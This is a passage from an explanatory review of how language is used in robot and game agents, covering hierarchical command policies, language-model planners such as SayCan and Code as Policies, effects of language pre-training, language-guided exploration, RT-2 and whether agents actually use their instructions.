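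One advantage of phrases over clusters is that a person can correct them. If the robot closes its gripper too early, someone can type "move arm forward", and the robot continues from there. With such help, RT-H succeeded almost every time. The researchers then trained it on 30 corrected episodes per task, and its success rate without help rose from 40% to 63%. They also trained RT-2 on the same number of corrections, made by steering the arm remotely, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that the steered movements were too different from those in the original data.

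The extra layer can also cause new errors. RT-H sometimes got stuck after grasping an object because it kept predicting "close gripper". More detailed phrases wouldn't necessarily help, since they give the low-level step more guidance but are harder to predict correctly.

### Commands at several levels of detail

Most systems connect the two levels with one kind of command. Planners built on pre-trained language models, for instance, usually send the robot subtasks such as "reach for the carrot". A subtask doesn't help if the robot doesn't recognise the object's name, and changing one word can make even a familiar request fail. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that the robot model π0.5 always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but succeeded only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate".

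Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained robot policies to accept six kinds of command:

- a whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot"
- a simple motion, such as "move left"
- a path for the gripper, written as a list of image coordinates
- a point in the image, for example one at which to grasp
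- a combination of these

Other AI models tracked the objects and the gripper in existing recordings and described each stretch of movement in all of these ways. This turned 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. Training is ordinary imitation learning, except that a randomly chosen command replaces the task label.

The researchers tested what such a policy can do with good commands by having a person act as the high-level policy. The person could change the command at most once every two seconds, so they couldn't steer the robot movement by movement. With all six kinds of command available, the robot succeeded nearly every time. When the person could use only one kind, the best choice depended on the task. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, because those commands didn't rely on the objects' names, and simple motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations.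 Task labels, the usual input for these robots, did worse than any other kind.

The most effective commands were therefore often not ordinary language. Image coordinates, for example, can be typed as text but specify a position much as a goal state does.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the person with Gemini 3.0, a general vision-language model, which chose a new command every 20 steps. It received descriptions of the kinds of command, and images and commands from earlier in the task. On multi-step tasks, it did better than the same model restricted to subtask commands. Since the two versions had the same history and nearly the same prompt, the difference mainly reflects the wider choice of commands.

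In one example, a robot that had to put a hammer on a towel kept reaching for a toy vegetable instead. The restricted model could detect the mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. With the full range of commands, the model issued a command to move right and up to the hammer's handle.

The high-level model has to discover by observation which commands the robot follows reliably, and it starts again with each new task. Chen and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to teach it in advance what the low-level policy can do.

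## How do language models break a long task into steps?

Jiang and colleagues had to train the high-level policy of their ball-pushing agent on each task. A pre-trained language model can fill the same role without training on the task, because its training text includes many descriptions of chores. If asked how to clean up a spill, it will list steps such as fetching a cloth, wiping the floor and rinsing the cloth. But it produces this list by predicting which words usually follow such a question, and its training text doesn't show whether a particular kitchen has a cloth, where the cloth is, or whether a particular robot can wring it out.

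### Plausible plans that don't run

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, 2022) measured this gap in VirtualHome, a simulated home where an agent can take 42 kinds of action, such as walking, opening and grabbing. They showed the language model GPT-3 one example of a task with its steps, then gave it the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast". Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task. The simulator checked whether the plan would run. To run, a plan must use actions and objects the simulator recognises, and its steps must be in a possible order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

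| Who wrote the plan | Judged correct | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-3, with each step translated | 66% | 73% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

GPT-3's plans scored higher for correctness than plans written by people, but the people could use only the simulator's limited set of commands, while GPT-3 had no such restriction.

To translate a step, a second language model turns it into a vector and finds the most similar of the 47,522 steps that the simulator allows. The allowed step then replaces GPT-3's own wording in the text that GPT-3 uses to write the next step. When the researchers translated the steps only after GPT-3 had finished the plan, just 40% of plans ran.

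Translation made some plans worse because a step like "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" has no single equivalent among the allowed actions. It also gives the model no information about the room. GPT-3 received no observations, so it would write the same plan whether the milk was in the fridge or already on the table.

### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a real kitchen robot that had already learned skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". Their system, SayCan, gives every skill a score before each step:

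score = p(description of the skill | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | skill, current state)

The first factor comes from the language model PaLM. SayCan uses PaLM to compute how probable each skill's description is as the next line of the plan, rather than letting it write freely, so the plan can't include a step that needs a vacuum cleaner the robot doesn't have. The second factor is a value function, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return under this reward is the probability of success.

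Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Possible next step | Useful, according to the language model | Likely to succeed from here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model prefers picking up the sponge, but the robot would probably fail, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Once it has found one, the value estimate for picking it up rises and the rule can choose that step. The table also shows a weakness of the rule. If the robot had no skill for finding sponges, the rule would choose the step of going to the table, which is easy but not very useful.

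Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and had people judge both the plans and the robot's performance. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. A policy that received the whole instruction, with no language model to divide it into steps, completed none of the tasks.

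Without the value estimates, 67% of plans were correct. In these figures, adding the estimates roughly halved the failure rate, from 33% to 16%, although the paper's introduction says they nearly doubled performance. Another method without value estimates let the model write freely and matched each step to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done, and 74% of its plans were correct.

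The value estimates helped most when the right plan depended on the robot's situation, for example on whether it was already holding the can. On the 11 such instructions, they raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. On plainly worded instructions they made no difference, with 93% of plans correct with or without them.

### How errors compound

Even a correct plan can fail because every step has to work. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a ten-step plan succeeds with probability p¹⁰. In the last column of this table, the robot can retry each step once, assuming that it notices every failure and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

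| Success per step | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |

A robot that sounds reliable at 90% per step finishes only about a third of its ten-step tasks, and one retry per step brings it back to 90%. Real feedback is less helpful than this. If the robot notices a failure with probability d and the retry works with probability r, the chance of getting through a step is:

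q = p + (1 − p)dr

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.9, a detector that misses a fifth of failures (d = 0.8) gives q = 0.972 and a ten-step success rate of 75%, compared with 90% for a perfect detector. Even with a perfect detector, the rate is lower still if the cause of the failure persists. For example, if a drawer has an awkward handle and a second pull works only 30% of the time, q is 0.93 and the rate is 48%. The robot then needs a different plan rather than another attempt.

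SayCan also produced correct plans more often than it carried them out. On 15 long tasks in the mock kitchen, 73% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 47% of the tasks. In a separate test with added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan adds each chosen step to the text of the plan whether or not the step worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the value estimates may change, but PaLM's input still describes the sponge as picked up.

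*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing information as lines of text. After each step, a trained image classifier reports whether the step succeeded. Another line can list the objects in view, and the planner can generate questions for a person to answer. The language model needs no extra training because it is only continuing a longer text.

The researchers compared this system with SayCan in 120 runs in a real kitchen. In some runs, people deliberately made a skill fail.

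| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, undisturbed | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Manipulation, disturbed | 13% | 25% | 33% |
| Moving and manipulation, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| All runs, disturbed and undisturbed | 31% | 49% | 60% |

People supplied the object lists in this kitchen, so the 49% is the better guide to what the robot could do by itself. In a separate tabletop test, the robot recognised the objects automatically. A planner that received information about the scene only at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. Updated object lists raised this to 45%, success reports to 40%, and both together to 90%. Without updated lists, the plan left out objects that had been hidden at the start, and without success reports, the robot didn't retry failed grasps.

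Feedback also allowed the planner to change its plan. In one example, the robot had to put two blocks in a bowl but couldn't lift the purple one. When the feedback said that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one. Incorrect feedback caused errors, because the planner retried steps needlessly after a false report of failure and left a step undone after a false report of success. Sometimes the planner chose an object that wasn't there, despite the feedback.

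Evidence of such recovery is still fairly rare. Guo and colleagues found that language was used to choose or order an agent's skills in 68 of the 105 papers they reviewed, but only 30 of the 105 reported that an observed outcome changed what the agent did next. The reviewers count a revised plan as a correction only if it changes the agent's behaviour.

### Plans written as programs

A list of sentences is a poor way to express a condition, a loop or a distance. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write the plan as a Python program. The model sees a few example commands with matching code, plus the names of functions that find objects and move the robot. For "put every cup to the left of the plate on the shelf", it could write:

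```
plate_x = get_position("plate").x
for cup in find_objects("cup"):
    if get_position(cup).x < plate_x:
        pick_and_place(cup, "shelf")
```

A loop lets the same program handle any number of cups. It can also build feedback into the plan, for example by moving a block 5 cm at a time until it has passed a bowl. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system asks the model to write that function too. On 37 robot programming problems, generating missing functions this way raised the best model's success rate from 81% to 95%.

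On a simulated table with blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues compared the method with a planner that writes sentences and with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The sentence planner couldn't attempt the spatial tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line.

| Tasks | CLIPort | Plans in sentences | Plans in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar instructions | 79% | 86% | 97% |
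| Several steps, new instructions and details | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Spatial, familiar instructions | 97% | – | 89% |
| Spatial, new instructions and details | 0% | – | 62% |

The trained policy did best on familiar spatial tasks but was no use on new ones. The method also ran on real robots, but only in demonstrations without success rates.

A program can use only what its functions provide. In 2022, no vision model could detect whether a path was "bumpy", so no program could react to it. The system also treated every request as feasible. It checked each program for dangerous Python commands before running it, but this check couldn't show whether the robot's movements would be safe or correct.

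The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) traces the development from Code as Policies to systems that write code, run it, monitor the result and revise it in a loop. Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), still names physical grounding as the central bottleneck. Code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random, and depend on its build, its calibration and its contact with objects.

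### A library that grows

A program that worked once can become a step in a later plan. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that collects such programs while it plays Minecraft:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's possessions and surroundings.
2. The system retrieves the five most relevant programs from its library, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can call them.
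3. The program runs. GPT-4 receives any error messages, along with messages from the game such as which materials are missing.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If not, it suggests a correction, and GPT-4 rewrites the program.
5. A successful program goes into the library with a description, which the system uses to find it again. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

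The language model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in the library. To test transfer, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows how many attempts succeeded and the average number of prompting rounds those took.

| New task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
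| Diamond pickaxe | 3 of 3, 19 rounds | 2 of 3, 36 rounds |
| Golden sword | 3 of 3, 18 rounds | 3 of 3, 30 rounds |
| Lava bucket | 3 of 3, 21 rounds | 3 of 3, 27 rounds |
| Compass | 3 of 3, 18 rounds | 3 of 3, 26 rounds |

The library cut the number of rounds by about a third, but the agent could do nearly everything without it. It also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with the library and in none without it.

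Other parts of the system mattered more for exploration. Removing the check that tasks were finished reduced the number of different items the agent found by 73%, and choosing tasks at random instead of with GPT-4 reduced it by 93%. The check once failed to accept spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Voyager also avoided the hardest part of robotics, recognising and handling physical objects, because the game supplied its state as text and the agent used ready-made movement commands.

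### Learning both levels

SayCan and Code as Policies use an unchanged general language model as the high-level policy. The company Physical Intelligence has instead trained both the high-level and low-level policies on robot data.

In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model turns an open-ended request into short commands for a vision-language-action model (VLA). If someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich and mentions an allergy to pickles, the high-level model might output "pick up one slice of bread". It chooses a new command every second, or immediately if the user interrupts. When a user said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down.

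Demonstrations rarely come with such requests, so Shi and colleagues generated the requests themselves. They cut the demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and gave each a label, such as "pick up the lettuce". Another model then took the images and the label as input and generated something a user might have said beforehand, such as a request to add lettuce.

The Hi Robot paper compares its system with a flat policy, a single VLA that receives the user's request directly. The flat policy did worse at clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries even when it was trained on the same invented requests, so the extra data can't explain all of Hi Robot's advantage. When told to clear away only the yellowish things, the flat policy often cleared everything. However, one of the two measures favours systems with a visible plan. It is the rate at which the chosen command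 matched the request, and an evaluator had to guess the flat policy's intended command from the robot's movements.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses one network for both levels, as RT-H did. Given "clean the bedroom", the network first generates the subtask "pick up pillow" and then the movements for it. RT-H's low-level step also received the original task, but π0.5's receives only the subtask, so it can't use any details of the task that the subtask leaves out.

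The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes, as well as data from other robots and the web. People also guided the robot through chores by telling it one subtask after another. The trained robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

To find out what the subtasks contributed, Black and colleagues changed the high-level part and compared the results on four chores in unfamiliar rooms. From best to worst, the main versions ranked as follows:

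- the full model, which predicts subtasks
- a model that trained on subtask labels but acts directly on the request
- a model that neither trained on subtask labels nor predicts subtasks
- the full model's low-level part with GPT-4 choosing the subtasks

The full model did better when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. The second version, which learned to name subtasks but didn't name them while it worked, came close to the full model. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to name subtasks.

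This seems to conflict with Hi Robot, where a flat policy trained on the same data did clearly worse. The tests probably explain the difference. The four chores used to test π0.5 were in its training data, and only the rooms and objects were new. Hi Robot had to handle exceptions and interruptions, so it benefited more from working out a new command each time.

In both studies, a general model did badly as the high-level policy. GPT-4o lost track of the task once the robot started moving, and once gave it the command "pick up bermuda triangle". Part of the problem may have been that both models had to choose commands from a list of common subtask labels. In a 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, the newer Gemini 3.0 did better with a wider choice of commands, which supports this explanation.

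## What does an agent gain from pre-training on language?

SayCan and Voyager use a language model as a separate planner and leave its weights unchanged. Pre-training on language can also change the learning agent itself. Researchers can start a policy from a language model's weights instead of random ones, give the agent representations of words and images already shaped by text, or use language to decide what the agent explores during training.

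A higher score doesn't show which property of the text produced it. The agent may have learned useful facts from the text, such as where milk belongs (in the fridge), or pre-training may just have made the network easier to train.

### Starting from a language model's weights

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) built a policy for household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home, from GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. The policy receives a goal such as "put two apples inside the fridge", a list of the objects in view and a record of its past actions. GPT-2 turns these into vectors, and a further layer uses their average to pick the next action. The policy learned by imitating 20,000 demonstrations from a planning program that had full information about the home.

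The hardest test used new combinations. Training goals mentioned both plates and fridges, for example, but never a plate inside a fridge.

| Version of the policy | Familiar kinds of task | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 weights, trained further on demonstrations | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Same network, random starting weights | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-2 weights left unchanged, other layers trained | 51.2% | 17.0% |
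| GPT-2 weights, with goal, history and view each averaged into one vector | 74.0% | 2.0% |

The pre-trained weights gave no advantage on familiar kinds of task but added 11 percentage points on new combinations. Presenting the input as a sequence mattered even more, since the policy almost never succeeded on new combinations without it. The paper also reports a 43.6% improvement over simpler networks, but those lacked GPT-2's architecture as well as its weights, so the 11 points are a better estimate of what pre-training contributed.

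Li and colleagues then shuffled the vocabulary, so that "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". Each word had a consistent replacement, but GPT-2's knowledge of forks and tables no longer applied. With 500 demonstrations, the policy succeeded on 18.6% of new combinations with shuffled words and 22.2% with normal ones. With 20,000 demonstrations, the figures were 58.8% and 58.2%. The words' meanings therefore helped slightly at most, when there were few demonstrations. The lasting benefit of pre-training must come from something more general, perhaps the ability to track which items in a sequence belong together.

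Even with the same main network, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms completed no VirtualHome tasks because they hardly ever reached a reward. In a separate test, the researchers let the agent explore, relabelled its failures with goals it had reached by accident, and trained it to imitate those episodes. It then completed 25.5% of tasks with new combinations, without expert demonstrations.

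### Wikipedia and random symbols

Language pre-training can also help with tasks that involve no words. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards without trying anything itself. One method, the Decision Transformer, treats each recording as a sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R̂ₜ is the total reward from step t to the end. If the rewards are 2, 3 and 5, the values of R̂ are 10, 8 and 5. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. To get good behaviour, the user starts the sequence with a high R̂, and the network continues with actions that would usually lead to a total that high.

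A language model also predicts the next item in a sequence. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) therefore pre-trained a small Decision Transformer on Wikipedia before training it to move simulated bodies. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, the pre-trained model averaged 78.3, compared with 74.7 without pre-training and 80.1 for a version that started from GPT-2. Training was also much faster with Wikipedia pre-training, taking 43 minutes on the walking task instead of 3 hours 14 minutes.

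Pre-training on images, written out as long sequences of pixels, worked very poorly, with an average score of 3.7. Reid and colleagues suggested that text and behaviour are both naturally sequential, whereas an image has to be forced into that form. They predicted that everyone would eventually use a pre-trained language model for offline reinforcement learning.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) challenged this conclusion a year later. It describes pre-training on sequences from a random Markov chain with 100 symbols. Each symbol has its own random probabilities for what comes next, so the sequences contain a pattern but no meaning. Another version draws every symbol independently with equal probability, so the network can do no better than give each symbol a 1% chance, whatever came before.

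| Pre-training data | Average score across 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 |

Scores varied by about 5 points between runs, so the small gap between Wikipedia and independent symbols means little. But Wikipedia clearly had no advantage. With 1,000 training updates on the Markov chain, the average was 70.5, about the same as with 80,000 updates on Wikipedia. Making each symbol depend on the previous five instead of one did not help. Similar pre-training also improved CQL, an offline method with a simpler type of network, from 78.0 to 84.9.

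The paper concludes that the network is unlikely to be transferring useful features from the random data, and suggests that pre-training makes later optimisation smoother. That would explain the gains on these movement tasks, where facts about milk and fridges were unlikely to help.

It is less clear whether the same explanation covers the household policy. The shuffled-vocabulary experiment showed that word meanings did not cause the final gain, but GPT-2's weights still came from training on real language. Weights trained on a random Markov chain might also have added 11 points on new combinations. Repeating the experiment with such weights would separate the benefits of language from those of pre-training in general.

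### Coping with the words people choose

Word meanings matter more when the agent has to understand a person. Agents usually train on sentences generated from templates, because reinforcement learning needs far more episodes than people could write instructions for. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pre-training could help agents trained on template sentences understand human ones.

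Their agent moved around a simulated 3D room and learned from template instructions such as "Put a mug on the tray". It had to choose among three movable objects and two places, so a random placement was right 17% of the time. The templates used only 19 different words. For the test, people described the tasks in their own way, with 180 different words and many typing errors, as in "Keep the cup in atub".

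The agent read instructions through BERT, a language model that represents each word, or piece of a word, as 768 numbers that depend on the rest of the sentence. BERT represents related words such as "mug" and "cup" similarly, so a policy trained on "mug" has a good chance of responding correctly to "cup". The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed because training them further on so few template sentences would have caused overfitting.

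Some agents also trained with artificial typing errors. Each letter had a 1% chance of changing to its neighbour on the keyboard.

| How the agent reads instructions | Template wording | Synonyms for both object and place | Human wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language pre-training | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| No language pre-training, with typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| Pre-trained word vectors that ignore context | 99% | 36% | 55% |
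| BERT, averaged over the words | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with extra attention layer and typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |

The first two agents had almost perfect scores in training but did worse than chance when both nouns changed. BERT made the biggest difference here, and the comparison with the context-free vectors suggests that representing the whole phrase helped. On human wording, the agent with plain BERT did worse than the one that had practised with typing errors but had no pre-training. The best agent needed both pre-training and practice with typing errors.

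Five people who tried the same tasks with other people's instructions succeeded about 69% of the time. This estimate is rough because each person played few episodes, but it suggests that many of the remaining failures came from the instructions. For example, "Put a toy on the bed" is impossible to follow reliably if several objects could be toys.

A pre-trained sentence encoder had similarly raised the success of Lynch and Sermanet's robot on unfamiliar synonyms. In both cases, pre-training supplied new names for things the agent already knew how to handle but did not teach it to handle new things.

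### Captions as a measure of novelty

Captions can shape visual representations in a similar way. CLIP learns to place an image's representation close to that of its caption. Two screens full of television static differ in almost every pixel, but a person might describe both as "a TV with no signal", so training draws their representations together. Several robotics projects feed such representations directly into the policy. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy et al., 2022) uses them only to guide exploration.

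When the reward for a task is rare, many algorithms add a bonus for reaching new states:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

The weight β sets how much novelty counts. In one method, the agent stores a representation of every state it has visited in the episode, and the bonus grows with the distance to the nearest stored ones. The bonus therefore depends on which differences the representation captures. An agent that circles a table sees a new image at every step, so it can keep collecting bonuses without doing anything useful. If the representation reflects captions, most of those views count as the same table.

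In a simulated playroom, bonuses based on language or caption-trained image features improved sample efficiency by 50–70% on lifting and placing objects and by 18–38% on finding a hidden toy. In a simulated city, agents with captions covered up to three times as much ground as agents with ordinary visual novelty. Agents with caption-trained image features covered twice as much, without any text from the environment. The policy never received the captions or features, so it could act without them after training.

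To test whether captions mattered or any good image features would work as well, Tam and colleagues tried features from a network trained to name the main object in a photograph. These features helped somewhat with lifting and placing, but hurt exploration when the agent had to search cluttered rooms. Captions may work better there because they can describe several objects at once.

Another control tested whether captions help because of their meaning or only because they group many states together. The original agent earned a bonus when a captioning network predicted the current scene's caption poorly. The control gave each scene a fixed but arbitrary caption, assigned so that scenes with similar visual features shared one and each caption remained about as common as before. The agent still learned to lift objects faster than one with an ordinary visual novelty bonus, but it failed at placing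 and finding them. Coarse grouping was therefore enough for lifting, the easiest task, but the harder tasks required groups that matched the meaning of the scene.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong et al., 2022) studies games that already supply messages. In one, the agent has to find a magic wand, pick it up and zap a minotaur with it. Messages such as "You kill the minotaur!" mark progress, but most others are irrelevant or report silly actions.

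They adapted two existing methods. In L-AMIGo, a teacher network proposes a message as a goal, and the student earns a reward of 1 for reaching a state that produces that message. The teacher earns a reward if the student takes more than a set number of steps to reach the goal, and a penalty if the student reaches it sooner or not at all. After ten successes in a row, the threshold rises by one step, which pushes the teacher towards harder goals.

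In L-NovelD, the agent keeps its usual bonus for new states and earns an extra one when it moves to a more novel message:

max(N(ℓ_t) − αN(ℓ_(t−1)), 0)

N measures a message's novelty, and α sets the weight on the previous message's novelty. If α is 0.5 and novelty rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the bonus is 0.7. The agent can earn the bonus only the first time a message appears in an episode.

Across 13 tasks, L-AMIGo scored 47% higher than the version with map coordinates as goals, and L-NovelD scored 85% higher than the version without messages. Giving the agent a fixed reward for every message failed because many messages had nothing to do with the task.

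Replacing each message with an arbitrary number did not significantly change L-NovelD's score, but L-AMIGo scored 32% higher with real words than with numbers. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these games mainly by grouping states, rather than by expressing detailed relations between them.

This fits the playroom experiment. A number that always stands for killing the minotaur still refers to the same event as the message, whereas the arbitrary captions changed which scenes were grouped together. The categories that people express in words therefore seem to matter more for exploration than the words themselves.

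### Goals suggested by a language model

Novelty alone can't tell a useful discovery from a pointless one. An agent may find a new arrangement of chairs just as rewarding as learning to cook. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tried to solve this by asking a language model what would be worth doing. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

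1. A captioning program describes the agent's situation in words.
2. The language model reads the description and a list of possible actions, then suggests goals such as chopping down a tree.
3. After each action, the program describes what has just happened.
4. A sentence encoder turns this description and each goal into vectors, and the cosine measures how well they match.
5. If the highest cosine exceeds a threshold, the agent receives it as a reward.

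With a threshold of 0.8, the agent earns 0.9 if the best match between what happened and a suggested goal is 0.9, but nothing if the best match is 0.7. The system ignores goals the agent has already achieved in the same episode, so the agent can't earn rewards by repeating one.

The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. They added pointless actions, such as eating a zombie, so that common sense would help. Of the goals the language model Codex suggested, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. Another 13.6% didn't suit the situation, 16.4% violated common sense, and about 5% were impossible under the game's rules, such as building a house.

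Before they had a task, agents trained with ELLM covered more common-sense behaviours than other agents, and they usually matched or beat those agents on later tasks. Du and colleagues mostly relied on perfect captions from the simulator. A real robot would have to get its captions from a vision model, which would make mistakes.

ELLM depends on the language model's knowledge, since random symbols carry no information about which actions are useful. Consistent with this, Voyager found far fewer items in Minecraft when its tasks were chosen at random instead of by GPT-4.

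### Robot actions written as text

Robots need to connect this kind of knowledge to precise movement. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) did this by representing actions as text. It started from vision-language models (VLMs) with up to 55 billion parameters.

Each RT-2 action has eight parts. One marks whether the task is finished, three specify a change in the gripper's position, three specify a rotation and one sets how far the gripper opens. RT-2 divides the range of each of the seven continuous parts into 256 equal bins. If sideways movement can range from −10 to 10 cm, for example, each bin covers about 0.08 cm, and a movement of 2.5 cm to the right falls in bin 160. The model writes the bin numbers as a string.

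This needs no new layers. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of text. One of the VLMs already had a token for every number up to 1,000, and for the other, the researchers reassigned its 256 least common tokens to the bins. When the prompt asks for a robot action, the system blocks any token that isn't part of a valid action.

Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on robot demonstrations alongside the web data used to train the original VLMs, so the same network practised both describing pictures and moving an arm. The demonstrations came from 13 robots that people had operated in an office kitchen over 17 months. For each one, the input is a camera image and a question about what to do for the task, and the correct answer is the action string. The researchers increased the share of robot data in each batch so that the web data wouldn't dominate.

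RT-2 was tested in about 6,000 trials, which included unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and commands. It handled new objects much better than earlier robot policies did. It could place an object on a particular number or icon, although no robot demonstration had involved such a command. It could also pick up the smallest object or the one closest to something else. With an added step of written reasoning, it chose a rock as a makeshift hammer and an energy drink for someone who was tired.

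These commands are good evidence that knowledge from the web affected the robot's choices, because the robot data did not teach them. The comparison with earlier policies is weaker evidence about how much pre-training helped. One of them, RT-1, learned from the same robot data but had only 35 million parameters, far fewer than RT-2, so the difference in size could explain some of the difference in performance.

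RT-2 could use a familiar pick-and-place movement on a new object, but pre-training did not teach it movements beyond those in the robot data. Its largest version also produced only one to three actions per second and had to run on remote computers. Later vision-language-action models (VLAs) either still output actions as tokens or use a separate module to output continuous movements.

### Losing knowledge during robot training

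Training a VLM to control a robot changes the weights that hold its knowledge of objects and words. If every training example is a robot demonstration, the network can lose knowledge that no demonstration depends on, such as what an energy drink is. Brohan and colleagues therefore kept training RT-2 on web data alongside robot data, and found that the resulting policies generalised better than those fine-tuned on robot data alone.

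The concern persists in *World Action Agent*, where Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that training VLMs to predict actions "may weaken" their general understanding and reasoning, citing Hancock and colleagues (2026).

One remedy is to leave the pre-trained weights unchanged. This worked for BERT, because a separate network learned to process visual input and choose actions. It worked badly when the language model itself had to choose the actions. The household policy did far worse with GPT-2's weights fixed, and fixing the weights of the model pre-trained on Wikipedia lowered its score on a hopping task from 82.1 to 57.7.

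Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving an unchanged VLM tools for operating the robot. The model proposes a gripper position, receives a preview of the robot there and can revise the proposal before anything moves. Ordinary planning software works out the joint movements. This system averaged 75.6% on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It outscored the VLAs in the comparison and ASPIRE, a system that writes robot programs, which scored 72.0%. The previews and a library of skills drawn from expert videos may account for much of its success, so the result doesn't measure how much the VLAs had forgotten.

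The same researchers trained a small VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of the system at work. The model's success rate on tasks outside the training domain rose from 1.7% to 43.3%. Further training can therefore make a VLM more widely useful as a robot controller, at least when the model learns to choose tools instead of motor commands. Choosing tools is closer to what VLMs already do. The success rate doesn't measure whether the model kept the rest of its knowledge.

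Even mixing in web data doesn't ensure that a robot will use what it has learned. The VLA π0.5 was trained on web data too, yet it nearly always failed when "hot plate" replaced "stove" in a familiar request. It may have forgotten what a hot plate is, or it may still have been able to identify one in a picture but not connect the name to the movement. Asking the model about the picture would help to tell which. The remedy for forgetting is to protect the old knowledge, while a missing connection calls for robot training in which the right movement depends on the words.

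## Do agents use the instructions they are given?

A robot that has only practised putting the red cup on the shelf can do so perfectly without using the instruction, and it may put the red cup there even when someone asks for the blue one.

### When the scene gives away the task

The conditional entropy H(ℓ|v) measures how much uncertainty about the instruction ℓ remains once we know what the robot sees, v. If every training scene comes with a single instruction, H(ℓ|v) is 0 bits. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and someone who sees only the scene will guess the right instruction a tenth of the time.

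Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use this quantity to explain why vision-language-action models (VLAs) ignore instructions:

I(ℓ; a|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The left side is how much information the instruction adds about the action a, beyond what the scene provides. In imitation learning, it also equals how much higher the lowest reachable training loss is without the words than with them. If H(ℓ|v) is 0, the two losses are equal, and a policy that ignores every word can fit the demonstrations as well as one that uses them. With ten tasks in one scene, ignoring the words can raise the lowest reachable loss by up to 3.32 bits, so training pushes the network to use them.

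LIBERO is the most widely used benchmark for VLAs. It has 130 simulated tabletop tasks, and researchers usually report results on 40 of them, in four suites of ten. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the scene alone doesn't identify the task. In the other three suites, the objects and their arrangement nearly always reveal it.

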